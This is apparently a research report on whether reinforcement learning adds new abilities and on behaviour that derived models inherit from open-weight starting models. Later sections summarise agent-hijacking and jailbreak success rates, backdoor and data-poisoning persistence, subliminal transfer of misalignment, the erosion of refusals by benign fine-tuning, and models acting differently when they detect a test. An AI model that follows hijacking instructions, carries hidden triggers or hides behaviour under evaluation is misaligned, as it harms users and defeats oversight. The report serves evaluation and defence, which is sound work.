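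The experiment also shows that fine-tuning on a wide range of solutions can raise pass@k more than reinforcement learning does. Fine-tuning on the full training set, which had about 23 worked solutions per problem, gave a higher pass@8 and pass@32 on GSM8K than reinforcement learning, but fine-tuning on one solution per problem did not. Both kinds of fine-tuning lowered scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics by an average of 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged.

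Bansal and colleagues tried to combine the advantages of both methods by averaging an update from each at every step. Among the methods that used one solution per problem, this gave the highest pass@32. It also preserved general skills, but its pass@1 was lower than either method's alone.

### Composer 2's best-of-k result

The evidence from large-scale training is more limited. Cursor trained Composer 2, which has about a trillion parameters, on long sessions with tools, much closer to the multi-turn interaction that Yue and colleagues had suggested. During reinforcement learning, the model's average score over all attempts and its best score among K attempts, which is similar to pass@k, both rose steadily on held-out tasks and on CursorBench. Cursor concludes that training increased the range of problems the model could solve in repeated attempts, rather than only shifting probability among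 a fixed set of solutions.

Cursor does not specify K when discussing the result, which makes the result hard to judge. If K is small, both scores can rise even when training adds no new ability. For example, if training raises a model's success rate on a task from 5 to 30 per cent, its chance of at least one success in four attempts rises from about 19 to 76 per cent. But the starting model already had a more than 99 per cent chance of at least one success in 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues' trained models also did better than their base models at small k.

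Still, the result is evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't have to narrow the variety of solutions so much that the best score falls. Two features of Cursor's training may have helped. Cursor never trained on the same prompt twice, so the model had less opportunity to settle on one memorised solution per task. Later in training, Cursor sampled harder tasks more often, judging difficulty roughly by the number of turns and the amount of reasoning, which is similar to what Zhang and colleagues advise. Cursor did not publish a comparison without these features, so their effect is unknown.

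### Random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward, including some that had nothing to do with correctness. The model scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500 before this training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of the model's own earlier answers | 27.1 |
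| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, like a coin toss | 21.4 |
| An answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards thus produced a gain nearly three-quarters as large as correct rewards did. They contain no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must have come from something already in the model or the prompt. Shao and colleagues identified one source, Qwen's tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before training, it did this in 65 per cent of answers, although it could not run the code, and these answers were more accurate than the others. Training with random rewards raised the share to more than 90 per cent. Making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its score by 15 points without any training.

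Shao and colleagues attribute the increase to clipping, which in GRPO limits how much an update can change each token's probability. With a limit of 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1, while one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally on average, but clipping slightly favours what the model already tends to do. When the team removed clipping, some runs improved and others got worse, apparently by chance.

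Llama and OLMo 2 gained little from random rewards or got worse, so other researchers looked for an explanation specific to Qwen. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) points to contamination, meaning that test problems were in the training data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) summarises the main evidence. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6 per cent of MATH-500 problems from the first 60 per cent of their text, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark without contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards switch the model from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* also found that the official chat format lowered the base model's scores, so the starting score was probably too low, which may explain part of the gain.

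*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) disagrees with both main explanations. It reports gains outside contaminated settings. It also argues that clipping makes the model more confident, but that confidence alone doesn't improve its answers. It argues instead that a strong model produces few wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce mistakes less often.

A later experiment suggests that the state of the model matters too. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to OLMo 2 checkpoints from throughout pretraining and midtraining, and tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems. The table shows the average gains at three of these checkpoints.

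| Checkpoint | Gain with correct rewards (points) | Gain with random rewards (points) |
|---|---|---|
| After 34 billion tokens | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| End of pretraining, after 3.9 trillion tokens | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| After 5 billion further tokens of midtraining | – | 26.8 |

Memorised answers can't explain gains on newly generated problems. But midtraining included text selected for particular tasks, so the model may still have been familiar with this type of problem.

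To separate the effect of the model from the effect of its answers, Mao and colleagues trained the last two checkpoints on the same two sets of answers, with the same random rewards. With one set, the midtrained checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average, compared with 2.9 for the other checkpoint. With the second set, the average gains were 4.5 and 0.6 points. The proportion of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward was the same for both checkpoints, so the explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation* can't account for this difference on its own.

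The gains also depend on the prompts. In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs raised the score from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23 per cent. Clay and colleagues find that random rewards can improve a model when all the prompts come from a narrow field in which it is already strong, but make it worse when the prompts are varied.

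These results vary greatly between runs. Four of eight runs produced most of the 26.8-point average gain. Across twelve midtraining checkpoints, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8. The best run's score is also misleading, because identifying that run requires the correct answers, which the reward did not use.

Gains from random rewards are strong evidence that some apparent learning is elicitation, but they don't show that all of it is. At the end of OLMo 2's pretraining, correct rewards produced a gain more than 18 times as large as random rewards did. Correct rewards also had a clear advantage for Qwen on AIME 2025, whose problems were written after the model's training data, while the other rewards changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. A developer can use random rewards as a control in a short trial. If they produce most of the gain,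 a better prompt may produce the same improvement.

### Which disagreements are about definitions

Researchers disagree partly because they define a new ability differently. A language model normally gives every possible answer a nonzero probability, so strictly speaking, reinforcement learning can't make an impossible answer possible. Researchers who call an ability new usually mean that the starting model did not show it in a given number of attempts, k. A problem with a success rate of 0.01 per cent will look unsolvable about 99 per cent of the time at k = 128, but will almost always look solvable at k = 100,000.

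The result also depends on which model is used as the baseline. In Bansal and colleagues' standard method, supervised fine-tuning raised pass@32 considerably and reinforcement learning then lowered it slightly. The final model could therefore solve a narrower range of problems than the fine-tuned model, but a wider range than the pretraining checkpoint. A developer building a derived model could reasonably use either the downloaded weights or the midtrained version as the baseline, and should state which.

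Sharpening individual steps can produce a new ability on a whole task. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It completes the task on about 0.1 per cent of attempts, and its pass@128 is about 12 per cent. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95 per cent, the model completes the task on about 60 per cent of attempts, and at least one of 128 attempts will almost certainly succeed. The model could already do each step, but most users would say it had learned to do the task. This may be why experiments on long chains of operations or long programming sessions tend to support expansion more than experiments on short mathematics problems do.

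Other disagreements are factual and would remain even if researchers agreed on definitions. Researchers still don't know whether sharpening at large k is typical of long training runs on very large models, or how much of it comes from earlier supervised fine-tuning. Cursor is in a good position to find out because it has the original Kimi K2.5, its own midtrained version and the finished Composer 2. It could give each model several hundred attempts at the same private tasks and publish the full pass@k curves.

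## Behaviour inherited from the starting model

If later training mostly strengthens what a model could already do, it may also leave in place behaviour that the new developer never wanted. A derived model may inherit political slant and censorship, weaknesses in the code it writes, a tendency to follow malicious instructions, confusion about its own identity, or a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, asserts that each renamed derivative carries the original model's training and behaviour. This is plausible, but researchers have mostly tested the original models, so their results don't show how much of this behaviour reaches the new developer's customers.

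A new model is likely to inherit some of its starting model's behaviour. Training changes behaviour mainly on inputs that resemble the training data, so training on case law or code should do little to change how a model describes the Tiananmen Square massacre. Replay data, low learning rates and conservative merging protect the starting model's skills, and probably its other behaviour as well.

### Political slant and censorship

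The most systematic measurements come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. In September 2025, it published tests of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

CAISI asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in English and Chinese, and measured what percentage of the party's talking points appeared in the answers. Remler (2026) describes this method in *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The American models scored between 1.4 and 3.6 per cent. The table shows the DeepSeek scores. Those for V3.1 come from Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

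| DeepSeek model | Released | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | January 2025 | 0.9% | 9.3% |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | 15.9% | 25.7% |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | 5% | 12% |

The table doesn't support Remler's conclusion that each newer, better Chinese model is closer to the party's ideology. V3.1 is newer than R1-0528, and CAISI considered it the best of the three, but its scores were less than half as high. A developer therefore needs to test the exact checkpoint, because an earlier or later model from the same company can behave quite differently.

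The results also depend on the language of the test. CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. In Chinese, the model's answers matched about 26 per cent of the talking points, compared with 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A developer who tested a model based on Kimi K2 Thinking only in English could therefore miss most of the slant that its Chinese-speaking users would see. CAISI had expanded its question set by then and warns against comparing these scores directly with those in its first report.

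CAISI ran the downloaded weights itself, so its results reflect the models rather than a filter in a company's app. Remler also cites research in which DeepSeek-V3, hosted by Microsoft, gave censored answers about Taiwan and Tiananmen Square. Changing the host does not change the weights, so these answers are still evidence about the original model.

Remler suggests that the slant comes mainly from two Chinese requirements. Developers must screen their training data, and their models must adhere to "core socialist values", which shapes post-training. Starting from a base model should avoid much of the slant from post-training, but it can't restore facts that the developer removed before pretraining. Remler also thinks some of the slant may come from unintended patterns in the data.

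There is much less evidence from derived models. Thomson Reuters edited the values of its Qwen models before midtraining, so it can't show how much slant would have survived legal training alone. To find out, the company would need to train another version without that edit.

Both CAISI and CNAS have a stake in the subject. CAISI's evaluations carry out part of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and the Commerce Secretary presented the first one as proof that American AI "dominates". Remler, a former State Department adviser, argues for more government testing of Chinese models. The CNAS report received funding from Coefficient Giving, though CNAS says it keeps full editorial control. CAISI's summaries include no response from DeepSeek or Moonshot, but the weights are public, so anyone can ask the same models similar questions.

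### Insecure code

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tests whether politically sensitive context makes DeepSeek-R1 write less secure code. CrowdStrike, an American security company, combined 50 programming tasks with 121 versions of the system prompt. Some versions mentioned who the code was for, such as a financial institution in Tibet, although this had no bearing on the task. It sent each of the 6,050 combinations five times, giving 30,250 responses per model. A language model then rated how secure the code was. On 85 responses that a person had also rated, it identified vulnerable code with 91 per cent accuracy.

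R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 per cent of responses when the prompt had no added context. According to Lawfare, the rate for a Western open-weight model was 16 per cent. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2 per cent. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43 per cent, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50 per cent. R1 also refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. In some of these cases, it had already planned the program in detail in its reasoning.

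The Tibet figure is less certain than it looks. Each version of the prompt produced only 250 responses, so 27.2 per cent is 68 of them. If the baseline used the same sample size, the difference is a little over two standard errors. Among 120 such comparisons, chance would probably produce one or two differences that large. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for several terms, including Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, but does not mention correcting for the number of comparisons. A pattern across related terms is better evidence than the single largest figure.

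CrowdStrike sells security products, so it benefits from concern about insecure code. However, it thinks DeepSeek probably did not deliberately train R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training on party positions may have taught the model to associate certain names with something bad, and that this affected unrelated work. This would be a case of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training changes a model's behaviour much more widely. CrowdStrike did not have enough information to confirm this explanation.

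It also tested one derived model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's responses. The results were largely the same and often more extreme. The weights came from Meta, so the behaviour probably entered through R1's outputs. A developer's model can therefore acquire such behaviour without using any Chinese weights. But the result does not show how much of the behaviour would remain if a developer started from R1's weights and trained them further.

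The American defence contractor Booz Allen (2026) compared four Chinese models (Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro) with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In more than 2,800 trials, the models wrote, modified and audited code, and some audits contained ten planted security flaws. The prompts implied, for example, that the user was a developer supporting a Chinese or an American government agency. According to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code Technical Appendix*, three of the four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the US government, and one produced 130 per cent more vulnerabilities. Claude did not show this effect.

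If Booz Allen divided the trials evenly, each model had about 560, spread over three kinds of task and several types of user, so individual comparisons rest on far fewer responses than the study's total. The choice of models is a bigger problem. Claude Opus 4.6 is American, but it is also closed and much more expensive to run, so the study can't separate the effect of nationality from other differences. An American open-weight model such as gpt-oss would have made a better comparison. Booz Allen also sells technology services to the US government and has a commercial interest in the security of government code.

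Kimi K2.5 is the starting model for Composer 2, but Booz Allen did not test Composer 2. Cursor's training on code quality may have reduced the effect, or may have left it unchanged if the training tasks never mentioned who the user worked for. Repeating the trials with both models would show whether the effect changed.

### Following malicious instructions

An AI agent may read emails, web pages and files that contain instructions from an attacker. CAISI uses the term "agent hijacking" for attacks that use such instructions to divert an agent from its task. In jailbreaking, by contrast, the user words a request so that the model answers something it would normally refuse.

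CAISI's 2025 evaluation found that agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. Ticong reports that in one test, R1 tried to send two-factor login codes to the attacker 37 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for American models. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, and the American models to 8 per cent.

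Later results show that not all Chinese open-weight models have this weakness. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), evaluators tried 31 publicly available hijacking attacks and used the most effective one for each model and type of task. None hijacked GLM-5.2. The model also refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused to develop a working exploit when the prompt did not state a malicious purpose. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, Tenet's starting model, also attempted such work.

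The GLM-5.2 comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between the models themselves, because CAISI tested the closed American models with their developers' additional safety systems switched on and the open-weight models without any. It is still the right comparison for someone who plans to download the weights, which come without such systems.

These results are all for original models. Resistance to hijacking may change more in a derived model than political slant does, because agent developers retrain how the model uses tools and build a new harness around it. Rewarding the model for completing tasks could make it more willing to follow any instruction it encounters, while training it on simulated attacks could have the opposite effect. A developer can't assume that GLM-5.2's good result, or R1's bad one, will carry over to a derived model.

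### Mistaken identity

DeepSeek-V3 often identifies itself as OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to congressional testimony by Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute. Mahmood treats this as a sign of how much DeepSeek trained on OpenAI's outputs. ChatGPT conversations copied onto public web pages could also have contributed to this behaviour.

US agencies have since made broader allegations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory published in September, names six Chinese companies that it says extracted billions of tokens from American models. It says Moonshot used data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2 and data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Some of the advisory's details can't be right. For example, it lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek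 distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until late September 2025.

If the main allegation is correct, a model built on Kimi may have behaviour inherited from an American model. The advisory also recommends that American companies subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers. Those altered answers could enter an open-weight model's training data and affect every model built on it, and the later developers would have no obvious reason to check for this.

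Remler reports that users of the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf noticed Chinese characters in the output, and that the underlying models, once jailbroken, produced output identifying them as GLM models from Zhipu, now called Z.ai. A model's old identity may therefore survive further training. But this is weak evidence of where the weights came from, because DeepSeek-V3's output can identify it as ChatGPT even though it contains none of OpenAI's weights.

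### Why a backdoor can survive further training

A backdoor is harder to find than the other problems because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. To see why further training may not remove it, let B measure how strongly the model shows the hidden behaviour when the trigger is present, and let L be the loss on the new training data. A small training step with learning rate η changes B by approximately:

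ΔB ≈ −η ∇B · ∇L

Here ∇B is the direction of weight change that strengthens the hidden behaviour, and −∇L is the direction in which the new data moves the weights. If the new data never contains the trigger, these directions may be nearly perpendicular. Their dot product is then close to zero, so the training has little effect on the behaviour and it survives. It may still fade over a long training run, since the same weights serve many purposes. A slant can persist for the same reason on subjects that the new data doesn't cover.

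Researchers have studied inherited behaviour for years by planting backdoors in their own models. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pretrained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) considered a developer who downloads tampered weights and fine-tunes them to classify text, for example to detect spam. They found that the backdoors still worked after fine-tuning.

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) extended this to chat models of up to 7 billion parameters. With 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data poisoned, three of four types of attack still had a measurable effect after supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The fourth, which was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not persist. Safety training deals directly with such requests, but not with the behaviour the other attacks were meant to produce.

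In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic gave models hidden behaviours and then applied standard safety training. The behaviours often survived, especially in the largest models. Training on prompts designed to provoke the hidden behaviour sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find. In testimony to a House committee, Fist of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, cited this work as a reason for concern about agents based on DeepSeek's models.

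Training on more clean data does not necessarily protect a model from poisoned documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested a simple backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to create it in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

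Clean data might even make the problem worse. If it contrasts with the poisoned examples, it could tie the bad behaviour more closely to its trigger by teaching the model when to behave normally. A developer should not rely on general replay data to clean a suspect model.

These experiments show that a backdoor can pass from a starting model to a model built on it. They are not evidence that any particular open-weight model has a backdoor, and CAISI's published findings on DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM do not report any. In CrowdStrike's test, R1 wrote worse code when the prompt included certain names. This resembles a backdoor because the code gets worse only in particular contexts, but it was probably not deliberate.

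### Subliminal learning

A model can also acquire a trait from training data that seems unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain list of numbers, then trained a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards.

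The effect also extended to harmful behaviour. The researchers repeated the experiment with a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code, and removed numbers with obvious negative associations, such as 666, from its output. The student trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to nearly 10 per cent of open-ended questions, while the original model gave none.

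Traits passed mainly between models with the same starting weights. Numbers generated by one model usually did not pass traits to a model from another family, so the signal can't simply be a hidden message that any model could decode. The main exception was between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which may have started from the same weights.

A simplified calculation shows why a shared start matters. Suppose teacher and student both begin with weights w, and fine-tuning moves the teacher by a small amount d. For a given set of inputs, let J be the matrix that translates small changes in the weights into changes in the output. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by:

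s = ηJᵀJd

The dot product of this change and the teacher's change is s · d = η‖Jd‖², which can't be negative. Whatever the inputs, the student moves towards the teacher or, at worst, perpendicular to the teacher's change. Copying the teacher's numbers can therefore also copy part of its preference for owls. If the two models started with different weights, J would differ between them and the guarantee would no longer hold. The guarantee also covers only one small step, so researchers have to measure how far a trait transfers in a full training run.

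Developers create the conditions for subliminal learning when they retrain a pruned model on the original model's outputs, or combine specialist models trained from the same checkpoint. If one specialist develops an unwanted behaviour, removing visible examples of it from that specialist's outputs may not stop it from passing to the combined model.

Training on outputs from an unrelated model reduces this risk, but the new model can still learn traits that are visible in the text. CrowdStrike's Llama result probably comes from ordinary imitation, since Llama and R1 did not share starting weights.

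### What a clean test result establishes

If a model passes all of n independent trials, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its failure rate is about 3/n, so 300 clean trials suggest a failure rate below 1 per cent. This limit applies only to the same kind of prompt, in the same language and harness.

Such a result is weak evidence against a backdoor with an unknown trigger. If the trigger would appear by chance in one prompt in a million, the chance that it never appears in 10,000 test prompts is 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent, so a model with the backdoor would almost certainly pass. Testing many random prompts is therefore much less useful than testing likely triggers, such as the names of customers or politically sensitive groups. An ordinary coding benchmark would not have revealed the pattern that CrowdStrike found in R1.

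Tests that use fixed attacks also have limits. GLM-5.2 withstood every public hijacking attack that CAISI tried, but CAISI also used software that searched for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the closed American models. Test conditions can also affect results, because a model may behave differently when it detects that its environment is artificial, as Composer sometimes did in training.

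A result for the starting model may not apply to the derived one. The developer can measure inheritance by giving both models the same tasks, with and without the sensitive context. Suppose the context raises the share of vulnerable code from 19 to 27 per cent in the starting model and from 12 to 20 per cent in the derived model. The derived model produces vulnerable code less often, but the context still adds eight percentage points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 19 to 27 per cent, the developer needs a little over 400 independent responses in each condition. Repeating a few tasks many times is less informative, because responses to the same task tend to share flaws.

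Developers can supplement these tests by searching the starting model's training data for suspicious material. This is possible with K2-V2, whose training data is public, but developers who start from Qwen or Kimi can examine only the weights.

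## Correcting values and preserving safety training

A developer can try to train an unwanted slant out of the starting model, but the same training can damage behaviour worth keeping. Most instruction-tuned models refuse some requests, such as those for help making a weapon. Further training can weaken these refusals even when the new data is harmless. They are often more fragile than planted backdoors, which can survive a good deal of further training.

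### Why harmless training weakens refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary instruction data made them more likely to comply with harmful requests.

Researchers usually measure the damage by the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that receive an unsafe response. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes a model whose rate is close to zero before a developer fine-tunes it to minimise the usual next-token loss on harmless examples. Because the data contains no harmful requests or refusals, the loss does not rise if the model stops refusing. Every example also shows the model answering, which may strengthen a general tendency to comply. This could be why refusals wear away faster than backdoors, since every prompt involves a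 choice between answering and declining, while ordinary data rarely activates a backdoor.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that triggers refusals of harmful requests, and that this also explains why refusals can be recovered. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) supports a similar explanation for models that process speech, where fine-tuning suppressed refusals but left the internal detection of harmful content intact. If text models work the same way, a developer may only need to restore the link between detection and refusal, which should take less data than teaching the model what is harmful.

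Even fine-tuning on school mathematics can make a model less safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K with ordinary LoRA, and both became substantially less safe, though the loss was smaller than after training on harmful data. The paper's method, which limits changes to the model's refusal behaviour, preserved safety much better, but it can reduce performance somewhat. In a separate test with harmful training data, Qwen2.5-7B scored 63.5 per cent on GSM8K with this method and 72.5 per cent with ordinary LoRA.

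The training method also affects how much a model forgets. CapTrack, the set of tests that Thomson Reuters used to monitor forgetting, measures changes in a model's default behaviour as well as its skills. Its developers applied it to seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models adapted for law and medicine. According to the Thomson Reuters–Imperial Frontier AI Research Lab's *Publications*, supervised fine-tuning on instructions changed the models most, while preference training changed them less and sometimes recovered part of what they had lost.

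There is less direct evidence on midtraining and reinforcement learning. Both could plausibly weaken refusals. Midtraining data such as case law and code contains few examples of an assistant declining a request, and reinforcement learning that rewards finishing tasks gives refusals a low score. Thomson went through both stages, but its developers also trained it on safety tasks, so its results don't show what either stage would have done alone.

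### How Imperial College London changed Qwen's values

The slant researchers have measured in Chinese open-weight models includes evasion as well as opinion. The model card for Snowdon 1.1, reproduced by the hosting company FriendliAI, describes how such a model may discuss one region's politics candidly but deflect comparable questions about another. Researchers at Imperial College London made the Snowdon models by correcting this behaviour in Qwen. Thomson Reuters (2026) calls Snowdon the base model for Thomson.

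The researchers used a written constitution as their standard. It draws on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and requires a model to be safe, ethical, impartial and helpful, with safety and ethics taking precedence. The Frontier AI Research Lab, run jointly by Thomson Reuters and Imperial, published the constitution so that outsiders could examine and contribute to it. Another organisation can use the method with a different constitution.

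According to Imperial College London's *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach*, the researchers found patterns in Qwen's internal activity associated with the unwanted behaviour, adjusted the weights to weaken those patterns, and then trained the model to prefer answers that followed the constitution.

To find the pattern, they gave Qwen two sets of prompts on the same range of topics. One set triggered the behaviour and the other did not. The difference between the model's average internal states just before it answered gave a direction v:

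v = (μ_S − μ_N) / ‖μ_S − μ_N‖

Here μ_S is the average state for the sensitive prompts and μ_N is the average for the neutral ones. The researchers then changed selected weight matrices so that they contributed less along v. The simplest edit subtracts part of that contribution directly, but some of the weights it changes may also matter for unrelated skills.

Many different edits remove the same amount along v. Suppose the internal state has only two numbers and v is (0.6, 0.8). To remove one unit along v, the simplest edit adds (−0.6, −0.8). Adding (−1.67, 0) also removes one unit but leaves the second number unchanged, which is better if that number strongly affects other answers. Imperial's method estimates how sensitive the model's predictions are to each number and makes more of the correction where sensitivity is low.

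The researchers tried 201 versions of the edit and measured how much each changed the model's predictions on a broad set of prompts. For the same reduction in unwanted behaviour, their method changed the predictions 51 to 80 per cent less than the simple edit did. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the simple edit was selected to minimise a narrower measure of change.

### Training on the constitution

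The second step was a single pass of DPO. For some of the preference pairs, human experts corrected or rewrote a model's answers to fit the constitution, and the original answers became the rejected ones. The experts worked on topics ranging from mathematics and medicine to political disputes.

Three open-weight models produced further pairs on sensitive topics by rewriting Qwen's answers with the constitution as a guide. A judge model discarded refusals, deflections and rewrites that were outdated or too vague. This filtering makes sense for political questions, where the problem was unnecessary evasion, but it left almost no examples in which declining was the right response.

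Chen and colleagues report that realigning the larger model took about 210 chip-hours, compared with nearly 88,000 for Thomson's later training. Another institution could therefore easily afford the computation, but it would also have to pay for experts and tests.

The researchers measured the result with Perspective Bench, a set of prompts about contested geopolitical topics. Five language models grade each answer on six criteria and decide its ideological lean by majority vote. Both sizes of Qwen gained about 75 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Their general capability stayed within a point of its original level, and refusals of unsafe requests fell by only 0.8 percentage points.

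The researchers also used these measures to help choose the final checkpoints, which gives those checkpoints an advantage when they are scored. Evaluating them on a held-out test set limits that advantage but may not remove it. More seriously, the refusal score covers only one part of safety.

### What the wider tests found

Chen and colleagues also ran broader tests on the original Qwen models, the realigned Snowdon models and the finished Thomson models. The table shows the models' percentage scores in reasoning mode.

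| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | Snowdon, larger | Thomson, larger | Qwen3.6-35B | Snowdon, smaller | Thomson, smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 | 78.5 | 91.5 | 98.5 |
| Adversarial testing | 95.9 | 78.8 | 93.4 | 89.2 | 87.7 | 89.1 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 | 48.7 | 47.3 | 56.3 |

The adversarial tests cover 11,167 cases, including harmful requests, attempts to extract private data, and questions that invite the model to make things up. Realignment raised the larger model's failure rate from about 4 per cent to 21 per cent. Later training brought it down to just under 7 per cent, which is still about 1.6 times Qwen's rate.

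This looks very different from a 0.8-point fall in refusals. The range of the tests is a better explanation for the difference than the models' reasoning mode. The researchers measured refusals with reasoning switched off, but the adversarial score also fell without reasoning, from 93.6 to 78.8, so the mode can't explain the difference. The table shows four of the seven categories for the larger models, again in reasoning mode.

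| Category | Cases | Qwen3.5 | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of information | 2,700 | 94.7 | 65.2 | 89.8 |
| Harmful content and misuse | 4,190 | 93.4 | 74.8 | 91.2 |
| Jailbreaks and similar attacks | 1,077 | 99.0 | 93.1 | 96.0 |
| Political viewpoints | 450 | 97.8 | 72.4 | 93.8 |

The first two categories account for more than four-fifths of the additional failures after realignment. A test of whether a model refuses unsafe requests would not detect reliability problems, such as invented or unverifiable claims. But the harmful-content category is much closer to that test, and its score fell by almost 19 points. Most of its cases are altered versions of basic prompts, some disguised by encoding or unusual spelling. Snowdon may therefore have kept most of its refusals of plainly worded requests but lost more of its refusals of altered ones. Separate scores for the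 plain and altered prompts would test this.

The political results are also puzzling. Realignment raised the neutrality score by 34 points but lowered the score for political viewpoints in adversarial testing by 25. Perhaps a deflection counted as a failure in one test and a safe answer in the other. The smaller Qwen's results also varied greatly between tests. It scored 78.5 for political neutrality, but it can't have started much above 25 on Perspective Bench, because it gained about 75 points there.

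"Robustness" combines two legal tests, neither of which covers jailbreaks, though the name may suggest otherwise. In one, a user asks the model to draft an argument that relies on an overruled case, and the model should refuse or explain why the case can't be used. In the other, the model must detect that a question leaves out essential facts, such as which state's law applies.

The three larger models scored similarly on the second test, with Qwen at 52.7, Snowdon at 51.1 and Thomson at 57.9. If both tests count equally, their scores on the first must have been about 81, 33 and 63, respectively. The finished Thomson would then still be considerably worse than Qwen at declining to rely on an overruled case, which is a serious weakness in a legal model. The gap also suggests that realignment weakened the model's tendency to decline on much more than political questions.

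The edit may have contributed to this. If evading a political question and refusing a dangerous request share some of the same internal pattern, weakening one will weaken the other. The DPO pairs, which favoured engagement, could have had a similar effect. Chen and colleagues don't publish wider safety scores for the model between the two steps, so outsiders can't tell which step did more damage.

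The smaller model lost little in either test, so the large loss was not inevitable. The smaller model had less to lose, and the method may have improved between Snowdon 1.0 and the version used for this model, 1.1.

### How Thomson recovered

The later stages, which included safety training, are more likely than merging to have restored Qwen's refusals. Merging is unlikely to have done so because Chen and colleagues merged the midtrained weights with those of Snowdon, which had already lost much of its safety behaviour.

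The first round of DPO used a safety dataset from Nvidia and raised the development score for safety and values by 4.5 per cent. The first round of reinforcement learning then rewarded safe responses and correct behaviour under adversarial instructions. The team does not report how much each contributed to the final score.

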